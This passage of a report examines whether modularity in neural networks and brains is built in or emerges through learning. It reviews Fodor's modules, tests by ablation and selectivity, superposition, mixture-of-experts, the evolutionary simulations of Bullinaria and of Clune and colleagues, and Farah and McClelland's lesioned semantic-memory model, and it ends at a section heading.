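# Whether Modularity Emerges in a Shared Representation or Must Be Built into a Neural Network

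## What a module is and how researchers test for one

Modularity, in brains and in artificial neural networks, is the degree to which separate parts of a system do separate jobs. A network trained to recognise faces, read printed words and add numbers could develop a separate group of units for each skill, or it could spread all three skills over the same units. If the skills end up separate, either the designer wired the network that way or learning separated them. Psychologists and philosophers debated the same alternatives for the human mind long before anyone trained a large network, and much of the vocabulary and the best-known test come from that debate.

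### How several skills come to share one network

A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons. Each unit receives numbers from other units and multiplies each one by a weight, the strength of that connection. It then adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total (a common one turns every negative number into zero) and sends on the result, called its activation. The units are usually arranged in layers. An input layer takes in data such as the pixels of an image, an output layer gives the answer, and the hidden layers lie in between.

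Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. The training program compares the network's answer with the correct one and works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It then moves each weight a small step in that direction and repeats this over many examples, without any explicit instruction to form modules.

For any one input, the activations of a hidden layer form a list of numbers. A list of 1,000 numbers is a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. When faces, words and sums all pass through the same layer, they become points in the same space, called a shared latent space.

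Sharing weights between tasks can hurt performance, as an example with a single weight shows. Suppose the face task works best when the weight is 1, the word task works best when it is −1, and the error on each task is the squared distance from its best value. Gradient descent on both tasks together settles at 0, where each task has an error of 1. If the network learns faces first and words afterwards, the weight moves from 1 to −1 and the error on faces climbs from 0 to 4, an effect called interference. If each task has its own weight, both errors fall to zero. But if both tasks work best at 1, a second weight is unnecessary, and training on either task helps the other. So, in theory at least, whether learning should separate two skills depends on how much they have in common.

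### Fodor's modules, and the reply that learning makes them

The classic account of a mental module is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor listed nine properties of modules, each discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), and required only that a system have most of them to an interesting extent. He considered informational encapsulation the most important, which means that a module can use only its input and its own store of information while it works, not anything else the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the standard example, two equal lines, one with inward-pointing arrowheads and one with outward-pointing arrowheads, still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

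A Fodorian module is also domain-specific, meaning that it handles a narrow range of inputs, such as faces or sentences. It is largely innate, in that experience triggers it but does not teach it. Its other marks include speed, automatic operation, a fixed place in the brain and a characteristic way of breaking down. Fodor claimed modularity only for perception and language. He argued that forming beliefs could not be modular, because anything a person knows might be relevant to a belief.

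Brain imaging has cast doubt on the idea that a module has a fixed place in the brain. The fusiform face area, which researchers once took to be dedicated to faces, also responds to cars and birds, and imaging studies generally point to overlapping networks. Later theorists loosened the definition. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, proposed defining modules by functional specialisation, without requiring encapsulation or automatic operation. This definition suits artificial networks much better, because every unit in an ordinary layered network can receive input from every unit in the layer below, which makes strict encapsulation hard to achieve. Researchers can still check whether a part serves one function, and whether they can damage or change it with little effect on other functions. In the rest of this report, "module" means a part that meets both criteria.

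Connectionists, researchers who model the mind with neural networks, disputed Fodor's claim that modules are innate. Elman, Bates, Johnson and colleagues (1996) argued in *Rethinking Innateness* that adults' specialised mental parts need not have a specialised cause. Almost any skill becomes fast, automatic and hard to interrupt if people practise it enough under predictable conditions, so several of Fodor's marks of a module can result from learning. For example, chess masters show activity in specific brain areas at specific points in a game, and nobody supposes that those areas evolved for chess. The book's slogan, "Modules are made, not born", came from earlier work by Bates.

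The same group's *Innateness and Emergentism* (Bates, Elman and colleagues, 1998) distinguished three things that could be innate in a network: representations (weights set in advance), architecture (the kinds of unit, the number of layers, what connects to what) and timing (when each part grows or learns). Only preset weights could hold detailed knowledge such as a grammar, and the group thought these very unlikely in the human cortex. One of their arguments was that there are too few genes to specify the connections, with about 10<sup>14</sup> connections and, by their estimate, about a million genes. This argument is weaker than it looks, because genes could specify a great deal if they combined like letters of an alphabet, and the group had to add that they do not. The surgical evidence is stronger. When experimenters rerouted input from the eye to an animal's auditory cortex, the auditory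 cortex developed a map of the visual field.

Changing only the schedule of training can determine whether a network learns a task. Elman trained a recurrent network, one that feeds its own previous state back in as input, to predict the next word in an artificial language with embedded clauses. The network failed when it was trained on the full mixture of sentences from the start with a constant memory. It succeeded if it saw simple sentences first, or if it saw the full mixture but its memory faded quickly at the start and lengthened later. Elman built no grammar into the weights, but he did design the schedules that worked.

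The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a co-author of *Rethinking Innateness*, had already taken a position between Fodor and Jean Piaget, who explained development by general stages. Karmiloff-Smith (1994), in *Précis of Beyond Modularity*, argued that the mind starts without ready-made modules and gradually undergoes "modularization", helped by small inborn biases that direct an infant's attention to the right inputs. This view became known as neuroconstructivism. Thomas and Richardson, in *Atypical Representational Change*, cite infant recordings that fit it. Spoken words evoke responses on both sides of the brain at 13 to 17 months and more focused, left-sided responses at 20 months, and the shift tracks word comprehension more closely than age. In the proposed mechanism they describe, some brain areas suit certain computations slightly better from the start, areas compete for each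 kind of input, and the winner specialises further.

Defenders of innate modules replied that nobody knows enough about the infant brain to rule out modules that mature late. That is a fair point about brains, but it is much weaker for an artificial network, whose starting weights are usually random numbers that anyone with the code can inspect.

### Built in, emergent or graded

The dispute has three positions when applied to artificial networks. The first is that modularity has to be built in, because separate parts appear only where the designer fixes them in the connections or the routing before training. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in a survey of neuroscience methods for studying AI systems, say the usual method is to train independent networks on separate inputs and have each do part of the overall task.

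The second position is that modularity emerges, meaning that specialised parts form during training in a network whose design does not separate them. Thomas and Richardson give a small example using a self-organising map, a sheet of 14 by 14 units that learns without being given correct answers. For each input, the unit that matches best shifts its weights towards that input, and so do its neighbours. The inputs were 185 items such as animals, fruit, tools and vehicles, described by 154 yes-or-no features. Regions for the categories formed on the sheet, and living things always ended up apart from non-living ones. The regions were still present on a 7-by-7 sheet, but each unit responded to more items and the map distinguished fewer of them.

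Then the experimenters stopped the neighbours from learning along with the winner. The regions disappeared, and only 16 of the 196 units stayed in use. So nobody had assigned a region to tools, but somebody had chosen the neighbour rule, and without it there was nothing to see. "Emergent" never means that the design contributed nothing. (He and colleagues call this sort of thing *encouraging* modularity, as against specifying it. Another example is to give units positions in a three-dimensional space.)

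The third position is graded specialisation, in which functions share some units or directions, and more closely related functions share more of them. Thomas and Richardson describe a model by Dailey and Cottrell that fits this position. Two subnetworks competed to classify images of faces, books, cups and cans. When they differed only in their random starting weights, one specialised in faces, but weakly. When one received the coarse information in each image and the other the fine detail, this small difference in suitability led the coarse one to specialise in faces much more reliably.

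### Selectivity, overlap and ablation

Researchers have three main ways to find out which position fits a given network. The simplest is to measure the selectivity of units. They show the network faces and objects, record each unit's activation, and look for units that respond more to one than to the other. A common index divides the difference between the two average responses by their sum, so a unit that averages 0.8 for faces and 0.2 for objects scores 0.6, and a unit with equal averages scores 0. Neuroscientists found the fusiform face area with this kind of contrast. The weakness, as He and colleagues stress, is that selectivity is only a correlation. A unit may respond strongly to faces even though no later part of the network uses its response.

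Overlap measures how much two functions rely on the same units. Researchers rank the units by how much they matter for each function, for instance by how much the error grows when they switch a unit off, and keep the top of each list. They usually compare the lists using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two functions each depend on 100 neurons and 20 neurons appear on both lists, there are 180 distinct neurons, and the overlap is 20/180, or about 11%.

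If researchers list the 100 neurons most important to each of two functions and the lists share 20, the overlap is 11%, or 20 of the 180 distinct neurons. Whether this suggests that the functions are separate depends on the size of the layer. In a layer of 500 neurons, two random lists of 100 would share 20 on average, so an 11% overlap is what chance would give. In a layer of 10,000, they would share about one, so sharing 20 would be strong evidence that the functions are related. List length matters too, because any two lists that include every neuron overlap completely. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the layer and the length of the lists.

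Ablation, or lesioning, tests which abilities causally depend on a part of the network. The experimenter removes or overwrites that part and sees which abilities suffer. According to He and colleagues, the usual ways to overwrite an activation are to set it to zero, set it to its average over many inputs, add random noise, or replace it with the value from a different input.

Suppose that removing one group of units cuts reading accuracy from 90% to 50% but leaves addition at 88%. This single dissociation does not establish that the units form a reading module, because reading may be the more fragile skill and fail first whichever units the experimenter removes. *Rethinking Innateness* describes such a case. In Marchman's simulations of the English past tense, diffuse damage to a whole network hurt regular verbs more than irregular ones, although the network had no part dedicated to regular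 verbs.

Suppose that removing a different group cuts addition to 50% and leaves reading alone. Fragility cannot explain both results, because reading would have to be both more and less fragile than addition. This pattern is called a double dissociation, and it became the standard because it rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It is strong evidence but not proof, since networks without separate parts can sometimes produce one.

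A double dissociation also needs good measurements on both sides, as psychologists learned from the KE family in London. According to a short 1990 report, affected members had trouble with regular grammatical endings but coped with irregular forms. Pinker compared them with people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that seemed to show the reverse, and concluded that there was a double dissociation between two kinds of grammar. *Rethinking Innateness* recounts that the original past-tense test had four items: kissed, walked, went and was. A full study in 1995 found that the affected members did worse on 12 of 13 language tests, scored about 20 points lower in both verbal and nonverbal IQ, and had trouble with both regular and irregular forms.

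Testing for modules is much easier in artificial networks, because an experimenter can damage the same network thousands of times and restore it exactly. But He et al. point out that when a component of a trained network is removed, other components can sometimes make up for it. An ability that survives ablation may therefore still have depended on the missing part.

### When no neuron belongs to one function

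In their basic form, all of these tests treat individual neurons as the units that make up a module. That assumption can fail completely, even in a layer of two neurons.

Suppose the layer carries two functions, A and B, with strengths *a* and *b*. In the simplest arrangement, neuron 1 holds *a* and neuron 2 holds *b*, so *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 give activations of (3, 1). The layer has two modules by every test, because each neuron is perfectly selective, the overlap is zero, and removing neuron 1 destroys A but leaves B intact.

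Now rotate the whole arrangement by 45 degrees. The activations become

$$x_1 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

which here gives about 1.41 and 2.83. Both neurons now respond to both functions. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and people who study AI models call it polysemanticity. The Jaccard overlap jumps from 0 to 100%. Set neuron 1 to zero and both functions suffer, since a later layer now reads 2 for A and 2 for B, where the true values are 3 and 1. Every test reports that there are no modules.

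And yet nothing has been lost. A later layer can still recover each strength exactly:

$$a = \frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{x_2-x_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Removing a *direction* from the joint activity, here the diagonal along which A varies, eliminates A and leaves B at exactly 1. The functions are as separate as they were before the rotation, but they now use separable directions of the joint activity instead of different neurons. The rotated arrangement therefore has only subspace-level modularity, while the tidy one has unit-level modularity. Researchers have since organized such levels into a formal hierarchy. A null result from single-neuron tests does not show that a network lacks modules.

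Rotation does make some difference to real networks, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. In the rotated layer with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, neuron 1 should hold −1.41. An activation function that turns negative numbers into zero erases that value, which again leaves a reading of 2 for both functions. Lining functions up with neurons can therefore have a real advantage, and unit-level modularity, where researchers find it, may be more than an accident of the coordinates.

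Limited space is the other complication. Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions. If they represent three functions, with directions 60 degrees apart, a later layer that reads any one of them also picks up half the strength of each of the others, with a plus or minus sign. This is an example of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. He and colleagues describe superposition as the emerging view of how polysemantic neurons work. Some interference is then unavoidable, but a network can limit the damage by placing related functions close together, where interference may even help, and keeping unrelated ones as near to perpendicular as the space allows.

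## Shape and position in one small network

The most direct way to find out whether a network benefits from keeping two functions apart is to build it both ways and compare. Primate vision is a good test case, because people and monkeys use separate pathways to work out what an object is and where it is. One runs from the back of the brain down into the temporal lobe and handles properties like shape and colour, and the other runs up into the parietal lobe and handles location. Both start from the same image on the retina, so it is not obvious why the brain should split the work.

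### A hidden layer in two parts

Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are "What" and "Where" Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, reduced the problem to one a very small network could handle. The network's retina was a grid of 5 by 5 pixels, each on or off. Nine shapes, each a pattern of 3 by 3 pixels, could appear in any of the nine positions where they fit, which makes 81 images. For each image, the network had to identify the shape ("what") and its position ("where"), with one output unit for each shape and one for each position.

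Position is much easier to learn than shape. The top-left pixel of the grid lies inside the pattern only when the pattern is in the top-left place, so if that pixel is lit, the pattern must be there. The centre pixel lies inside the pattern in all nine places, but it is a different cell of the pattern each time, so its value alone gives very little information about shape. For these 81 images, a network with no hidden layer can learn position, but it needs hidden units to learn shape.

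Rueckl and colleagues put 18 hidden units between the 25 pixels and the 18 outputs. In the unsplit version, every hidden unit connected to every output. In the split versions, some hidden units connected only to the shape outputs and the rest only to the position outputs. They tried several ways of dividing the 18 units. *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks* (Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi, 2000), which reused the task, reports that the best division was 14 units for shape and 4 for position.

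The split network learned more easily, which is a little surprising because it has only 612 weights and the unsplit network has 774. The unsplit network can compute anything the split one can if its 162 extra weights are set to zero, so the split network's advantage had to come from the process of learning.

The likely reason is interference, as in the single-weight example but spread over hundreds of weights. In the unsplit network, every weight from a pixel to a hidden unit receives corrections from both the shape error and the position error, while no weight in the split network receives both.

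Rueckl and colleagues found that splitting the network helped "only under some circumstances", namely when both streams had enough hidden units. *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties* (O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues, 1990) summarizes the experiment with a similar condition, that the divided system was much more efficient if the hidden units were split in the right proportion. Rueckl and colleagues found that proportion in 1989 by trying different ones, so the modularity was clearly built in.

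### Experts that compete for the tasks

Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991) let training determine the division of labour among several separate subnetworks, called experts. Another network, called the gate, sets how much each expert contributes to the answer. This design is called a mixture of experts, and many language models now use much larger versions of it.

Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, give a later form of the system with cleaner mathematics. The gate computes a score $s_i$ for each expert and turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The output of the whole system is the average of the experts' outputs $y_i$, weighted by those shares:

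$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_i g_i\, y_i$$

What makes the experts specialise is the quantity that training maximises. It treats each correct answer $y^*$ as if one expert had produced it, plus some random noise of size $\sigma_i$, and asks how likely each expert is to have been the one. That probability is

$$p_i = \frac{g_i\, e^{-\lVert y^*-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_j g_j\, e^{-\lVert y^*-y_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_j^2}}$$

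An expert whose output is close to the correct answer gets a high $p_i$. Training corrects each expert's error in proportion to that expert's $p_i$ and moves each gate share $g_i$ towards $p_i$.

Suppose there are two experts, the gate gives each a share of 0.5, the noise size is 1, and on some shape image the first expert's squared error is 1 and the second's is 4. Then $p_1$ comes to about 0.82 and $p_2$ to about 0.18. The first expert was only somewhat better, mostly by luck of its starting weights, but it now receives more than four times the second expert's weight in training on this image, and its gate share rises as well. On the next shape image its lead is larger. Within a short time one expert does nearly all the learning on shape, and the other is free for something else. (If training reduced the error of the blended output instead, every expert would receive the same leftover error,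 and they would learn to make up for one another's mistakes.)

For the what-and-where problem, Jacobs and Jordan changed the set-up slightly so that the system did one task at a time and a label told it which. They supplied three experts, with 36 hidden units, 18 hidden units and none. In every simulation, one of the larger experts learned shape and the expert without hidden units learned position, although one large expert could have learned both tasks or the two larger experts could have learned one each. This is a stronger result than separation alone, because each task went to a subnetwork with a suitable structure. The same principle applies to Dailey and Cottrell's competing face and object networks, where the network with coarse input learned the faces.

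The division of labour emerged in the sense that nobody told the system which expert should do what. But the experts were separate from the start, and the gate received only the task label, never the image. It therefore had to give the experts the same shares for every image within a task, so any division could only fall between shape and position. In *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* (2007), Bullinaria makes the general objection that it is difficult to set up such a system without an inherent bias towards modularity.

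In Jacobs and Jordan's other experiment, six experts learned to move a simulated two-joint robot arm carrying different loads. The gate received the identity of each load but not its mass. The system learned considerably faster than a single network, and it assigned experts by mass category, such as light, medium or heavy. Loads that needed similar control shared an expert, even though the gate's input didn't indicate which loads were similar.

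### Evolving the wiring

If separate parts make learning easier, a process that tries many wiring plans and keeps the best learners should arrive at separate parts by itself. Di Ferdinando and colleagues tested this with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection by repeatedly copying the best networks in a population with small random changes. Each of the 18 hidden units had a gene that determined whether it connected to the shape outputs, the position outputs or both.

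Their first attempt, in which the genes specified the weights as well as the wiring, failed. After 10,000 generations the error was still about 40, whereas the best network of 1989 had reached practically zero. Early in the run, the networks that reproduced had mastered the easy position task, and they tended to assign most of their hidden units to position. When shape began to matter, random mutation could not reassign those units to it. In the second attempt, evolution set only the wiring, and each network learned its weights from scratch by gradient descent. On average, 12.2 hidden units served only shape, 4.7 only position and 1.1 both, with an error of 1.6. That is close to the split that Rueckl and colleagues had found by hand.

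The case for modules seemed strong at this point. Bullinaria then changed the error formula, which everyone had carried over from the 1989 study.

His hidden layer also had three groups of units, which connected to only the shape outputs, only the position outputs, or both. Evolution set the sizes of the groups, the learning rates and the ranges for the random starting weights. The fittest half of each population of 100 networks produced the next generation, which did not inherit learned weights. A network was fitter if it needed fewer passes through the 81 images before it classified all of them correctly.

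With the squared error measure used in 1989, all ten runs with 32 hidden units led to a purely modular design that assigned most units to shape. With cross-entropy, another standard error measure, the runs led to a purely non-modular design in which every hidden unit served both tasks. The non-modular networks with cross-entropy learned significantly faster than the modular networks with squared error.

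To check that evolution had not got stuck, Bullinaria forced each kind of network into the opposite design and trained it thousands of times. It learned more slowly in every case. But the error measure mattered more than the architecture, since a cross-entropy network with modular wiring, which suited it less, still learned faster than a squared-error network with the wiring that suited it better.

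### Why squared error makes interference expensive

The explanation lies in the network's last step, where each output unit passes its total through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The slope at an output value $o$ is $o(1-o)$, so the curve is steepest at the midpoint, where the slope is 0.25, and almost flat near 0 and 1.

Bullinaria put the two error measures into a single formula, with a dial $\mu$ that runs from 0 (pure squared error) to 1 (pure cross-entropy). The change to the weight between hidden unit $i$ and output unit $j$ is

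$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, h_i\,(t_j - o_j)\,\big[(1-\mu)\,o_j(1-o_j) + \mu\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $h_i$ is the activation of the hidden unit, $t_j$ is the correct output and $o_j$ is the actual output. With squared error, the bracket is the slope of the sigmoid. With cross-entropy, the slope cancels out and the bracket is 1.

An output that should be 1 but is 0.01 is almost completely wrong. Leaving out the factors $\eta$ and $h_i$, its correction under cross-entropy is 0.99. Under squared error it is 0.99 × 0.0099, or about 0.0098, a hundred times smaller. Squared error gives an undecided output of 0.5 a correction of 0.125, about thirteen times larger than the one it gives the output of 0.01, even though the undecided output is less wrong.

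When two tasks share hidden units, they interfere with each other, and a correction for shape occasionally pushes a position output to the wrong end of the sigmoid curve. Cross-entropy corrects this in a few more training steps, but with squared error the output barely moves because the curve is flat there. Keeping the tasks on separate units therefore helps when training with squared error, because it prevents these mistakes.

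Bullinaria tested this explanation with two common repairs for squared error. One sets the targets to 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1, so that training pushes outputs less strongly toward the ends of the curve. The 1989 study and Bullinaria's first squared-error runs both used these targets. The other repair adds 0.1 to the slope so that it never reaches zero. If flat slopes are what make modules worthwhile, modules should help less the better a repair works.

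| Error measure | Multiplier on the error when an output that should be high stands at 0.01 | Speed of learning | Wiring that evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, targets 0 and 1 | 0.0099 | slowest | modular |
| Squared error, targets 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.0099, but outputs reach 0.01 less often | third | modular |
| Squared error, 0.1 added to the slope | 0.11 | close second | non-modular |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | fastest | non-modular |

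Bullinaria then let the parameter $\mu$ evolve along with everything else. It settled very close to 1, the wiring became fully shared, and the networks learned all 81 images in about 18 passes. The shared design won at every network size from 9 hidden units, the minimum for the task, to 1,000. Hüsken, Igel and Toussaint, using a finer-grained measure of modularity, had likewise found in 2002 that pressure for fast learning favoured modules when networks were trained with squared error, but they could not reproduce this with cross-entropy.

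The 1989 advantage was real, but much of it came from a poor match between the error measure and the output units. Full sharing lets every hidden unit contribute to both tasks, but it also lets the tasks interfere with each other. With cross-entropy, the interference did little enough harm that the extra capacity outweighed it.

Bullinaria measured modularity by counting connections, so a network he classed as "non-modular" could still hold shape and position in separable directions of its hidden layer's joint activity, even if every hidden unit fed both sets of outputs. He also notes that ordinary gradient descent tends to spread processing over all the hidden units. The modules that did appear in his simulations came from selection among wiring plans over thousands of generations, not from learning within a single network.

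### When connections are scarce

Brains cannot connect every neuron to every other, because the wiring would take up too much room. So Bullinaria repeated the evolution with 72 hidden units, cross-entropy available, and a cap on the fraction $f$ of possible connections that a network could have. Evolution could stay under the cap by thinning out connections at random and leaving all units shared, or by cutting whole groups of connections so that some units served a single task.

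As the cap on the proportion of possible connections was lowered from 1 to one half, the number of shared units fell almost in a straight line to about zero, and it stayed there at every lower cap. Real brains have far fewer than half of the possible connections, and Bullinaria concluded that this gives a clear reason for brains to be modular.

The exact threshold deserves some suspicion, though, because most of it follows from arithmetic. Shape and position have nine outputs each, so a unit that serves one task uses half of its possible output connections and a unit that serves both uses all of them. If evolution removes only the connections that make units shared, and none at random, the number of shared units out of a total of $N$ has to be

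$$N_{\text{shared}} = (2f - 1)\,N$$

With 72 units, that gives 72 shared units at $f = 1$, 36 at $f = 3/4$ and none at $f = 1/2$. The result is informative because evolution produced this arrangement when it could also have produced random thinning, and because the units stayed dedicated below $f = 1/2$, where some thinning within the groups is unavoidable.

But one half is special only because there are two tasks of equal size. With ten such tasks, a dedicated unit would use a tenth of its possible connections, and at $f = 0.3$ each unit could still serve three tasks. A brain with sparse wiring and many tasks might therefore have many partly shared units, which is closer to graded overlap than to separate modules. Bullinaria's simulations never had more than two tasks, so they cannot show whether this happens.

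When connections were limited, modularity was the best way to use them, but the networks learned fastest with all their connections in place. Learning slowed sharply as the cap approached the minimum needed for the tasks.

### A second pair of tasks

The 81 images don't test how a network handles new inputs, because it is trained on all of them and then judged on the same ones. Bullinaria's second set of tasks fixed this by using a newly drawn pair of numbers between 0 and 1 as each input. The network had to classify every pair in two different ways at once. For example, the numbers could be two measurements of an animal, and the questions could be whether it is good to eat and whether it is dangerous. Fitness was the number of blocks of 400 examples a network needed before it got a whole block right, with the network tested on each example before training on it.

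Bullinaria compared two cases, each with 200 hidden units, and found that the value of modules depended on the tasks. In the first, the networks learned a two-way and a three-way classification. As with shape and position, fully shared units did best when all connections were allowed, and modules appeared as fewer were allowed. In the second, both classifications were two-way, and a modular design did best at every level of connectivity, even with all connections allowed. In both cases, the networks were consistently modular when fewer than half the connections were available.

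The second case is important because the poor error measure cannot explain it. In these runs Bullinaria let the learning rule evolve as well, and separation still helped with every connection allowed. According to him, the advantage depended on how the two classifications overlapped, how difficult each was, how complicated the boundaries between classes were and how many classes there were. He could not turn this into a rule for deciding in advance when to separate two tasks. The single-weight example suggests that related tasks should share and conflicting ones should be separated. That is probably right, but in these simulations there was no simple way to measure before training how related two tasks were.

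### Short wires, changing goals and the price of a connection

Bullinaria's cap limited how many connections a network could have, regardless of their length. Jacobs and Jordan had already studied length in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections* (1992). They started from evidence that newborn brains may be less modular than adult ones, and asked what could produce modules during development. In their model, units had positions in space and nearby units were more likely to connect. With this bias, the what-and-where network tended to become modular.

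Di Ferdinando and colleagues objected that Jacobs and Jordan had positioned the units by hand, in an arrangement that favoured separate modules. Bowers and Bullinaria (2005) later simulated networks growing from stem cells along chemical gradients, and saw no modularity until they both limited the length of connections and placed the two groups of output units far enough apart. A preference for short connections seems to produce modules, but only if the output units for the two tasks are already separated.

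Another proposal is that modules evolve because the environment keeps changing. Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved networks whose goal switched periodically, with each new goal combining the same subproblems in a new way. These networks became modular and adapted quickly to each switch. Networks evolved with a constant goal did not become modular and adapted more slowly to a new one. Nobody knows how many natural environments change in this way, or whether they change often enough, which weakens the idea as an explanation of modularity in biology.

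Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, showed that modularity can evolve under a constant goal if connections are penalised. Their networks received eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether both sides contained an object, meaning one of a set of target patterns. Evolution set the connections and their strengths, and the networks did not learn during their lifetimes. In half of the experiments, selection depended only on correct answers. In the other half, it also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, though this cost was applied only a quarter of the time.

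Clune and colleagues measured modularity with a score called Q. A program finds the best way to divide the network into clusters, and Q compares the number of connections inside the clusters with the number expected in a random network with as many connections. After 25,000 generations, Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The connection cost also improved performance. The median network answered every case correctly with it and 98% of cases without it. They suggest this is because a network with fewer connections has fewer numbers to get right.

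They also searched for the best network at every combination of modularity and wiring cost. Perfect networks existed at almost every combination, whether modular or not, so selection for accuracy alone did not favor modular ones. Among the perfect networks with the lowest wiring cost, however, nearly all were modular, so selecting for low cost as well pushed the populations toward modularity.

Part of the effect might have come from geometry, since the left and right pixels were already in different places. Clune and colleagues tested this objection, which also applies to the short-wire model. Q still reached 0.35 when they scattered the input positions at random, and the results were similar when they penalized the number of connections and ignored their length.

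Even so, Q measures how clustered a network's wiring is, which doesn't show whether the clusters do separate jobs. In one control, the network had to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on, a task with no left and right parts to separate. Q was still higher with the connection cost than without it, although lower than on the two-part task. Networks with low connection costs tend to form clusters whether or not there are separate jobs for the clusters to do. It is therefore more informative that the left and right pixels ended up in different clusters in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none without it. The two-part task was also easier to split into modules than what-and-where, because each side's object depends on its own four pixels, while shape and position both depend on the whole image.

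Combining Kashtan and Alon's changing goals with the connection cost gave more modularity than either did alone. With a constant goal, the cost gave about as much modularity as changing goals did at their most effective, and considerably more than they did when the goal changed too slowly.

Modular networks also adapted faster when the task changed. Clune and colleagues took networks that could perfectly judge whether there was an object on both sides, then switched the task to judging whether there was an object on either side. The new task needed the same two detectors, combined differently. Networks evolved with a connection cost took a median of 3 generations to adapt, and those evolved without one took 65. In the opposite direction, the medians were 12 and 222.5.

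## Damaged networks that read words and name objects

When a patient with brain damage has lost one ability and kept another, psychologists usually infer that the brain has a separate part for the lost ability. Around 1990 some of them began to damage small neural networks, with the advantage of knowing how each network was wired beforehand. These networks could lose one category of knowledge and keep another even though no unit was dedicated to either category. This selective loss came from how the network represented the items, and psychologists argued for years about whether it counted as modularity.

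### Losing animals but keeping tools

Semantic memory is a person's general knowledge of things and words, for example what a parrot is or what a compass is for. In 1984 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described four patients who had recovered from herpes encephalitis, a brain infection, but had lost much of their knowledge of living things. One of them, JBR, identified 90% of pictures of nonliving things and 6% of pictures of living things. JBR defined a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers" and an ostrich as "unusual". Two other patients had the opposite problem after large strokes in the left hemisphere. One of them, VER, matched spoken words to pictures correctly for 96% of flowers but only 63% of objects.

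Warrington's group preferred to explain this double dissociation by separate stores of visual and functional knowledge in the brain, rather than separate stores for living and nonliving things. People tell a leopard from similar animals mostly by how it looks, and a desk from other furniture mostly by what it is for. If the brain keeps visual and functional knowledge in different places, damage to the visual store will mainly affect knowledge of living things. Some exceptions to the split between living and nonliving things fit this idea. The patients who had lost knowledge of living things also did badly on gemstones and fabrics, and a patient who had lost knowledge of most nonliving things still knew about bridges and windmills.

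But JBR could say nothing about parrots, although a person who has lost only visual knowledge should still know that they talk. Another patient recognised only 58% of animals from nonvisual descriptions that healthy people find easy, such as "king of the jungle".

Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, showed that the two-store explanation could account for this. They first asked 42 students to underline words in dictionary definitions. Half underlined words about a thing's appearance, and the other half words about what it does or is for. Living things averaged 2.68 visual descriptions and 0.35 functional ones, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1. Nonliving things also had more visual descriptions than functional ones, but the gap was much smaller, with averages of 1.57 and 1.11.

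Their network had 24 units for an object's name, 24 for its picture and 80 semantic units, of which 60 were visual and 20 functional. The name and picture units were connected only through the semantic units. Random patterns over these units represented ten living and ten nonliving things. In keeping with the students' ratios, living things used an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and nonliving things 9.4 and 6.7. The network learned to produce an object's meaning and name from its picture, and its meaning and picture from its name. For each input, the units passed activation back and forth for ten rounds.

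Farah and McClelland then destroyed some of the visual or functional units and counted how often the network still linked names and pictures correctly.

| Semantic units destroyed | Living things correct | Nonliving things correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 60% of visual units | 70% | 88% |
| 80% of visual units | 22% | 80% |
| 99% of visual units | 5% | 73% |
| 60% of functional units | 100% | 88% |
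| 99% of functional units | 100% | 73% |

The proportions of features account for most of this. In the network, a living thing's meaning is about 88% visual features and 12% functional features, while a nonliving thing's is about 58% visual and 42% functional. Destroying the visual units therefore removes almost all of a living thing's meaning but leaves a usable part of a nonliving thing's. Destroying the functional units impairs nonliving things more.

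The network also lost some functional knowledge of living things when the damage was purely visual. After destroying 99% of the visual units, Farah and McClelland compared the activity of the untouched functional units with the correct pattern, on a scale where the undamaged network scores 1. The score was 0.81 for nonliving things and 0.65 for living things. A unit in this network needs input from the other units in the same pattern to reach its proper activation, and a living thing's two functional units lose nearly all of that input when its sixteen visual units are destroyed. Farah and McClelland called this a "critical mass" effect, and it explains why a patient with purely visual damage might forget that parrots talk.

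Farah and McClelland used the same network to explain a stranger case, a patient who identified 94% of living things from pictures but only 33% from their spoken names. The neuropsychologists who studied him had suggested that there are separate stores for each combination of category and sense. When Farah and McClelland cut 80% of the connections from the name units to the visual semantic units, the network identified 30% of living things and 66% of nonliving things from their names, and it made no mistakes with pictures.

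The pattern held in four variants of the network, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units. The selective loss of nonliving things was the weaker result, though. When Farah and McClelland scored the whole semantic pattern instead of counting correct matches, destroying 99% of the functional units left a score of 0.36 for nonliving things and 0.40 for living things, which is barely a dissociation. They had also built the division between visual and functional knowledge into the network. Only the split between living and nonliving things emerged, and it did so because it is correlated with the built-in division.

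### Concrete words and abstract words

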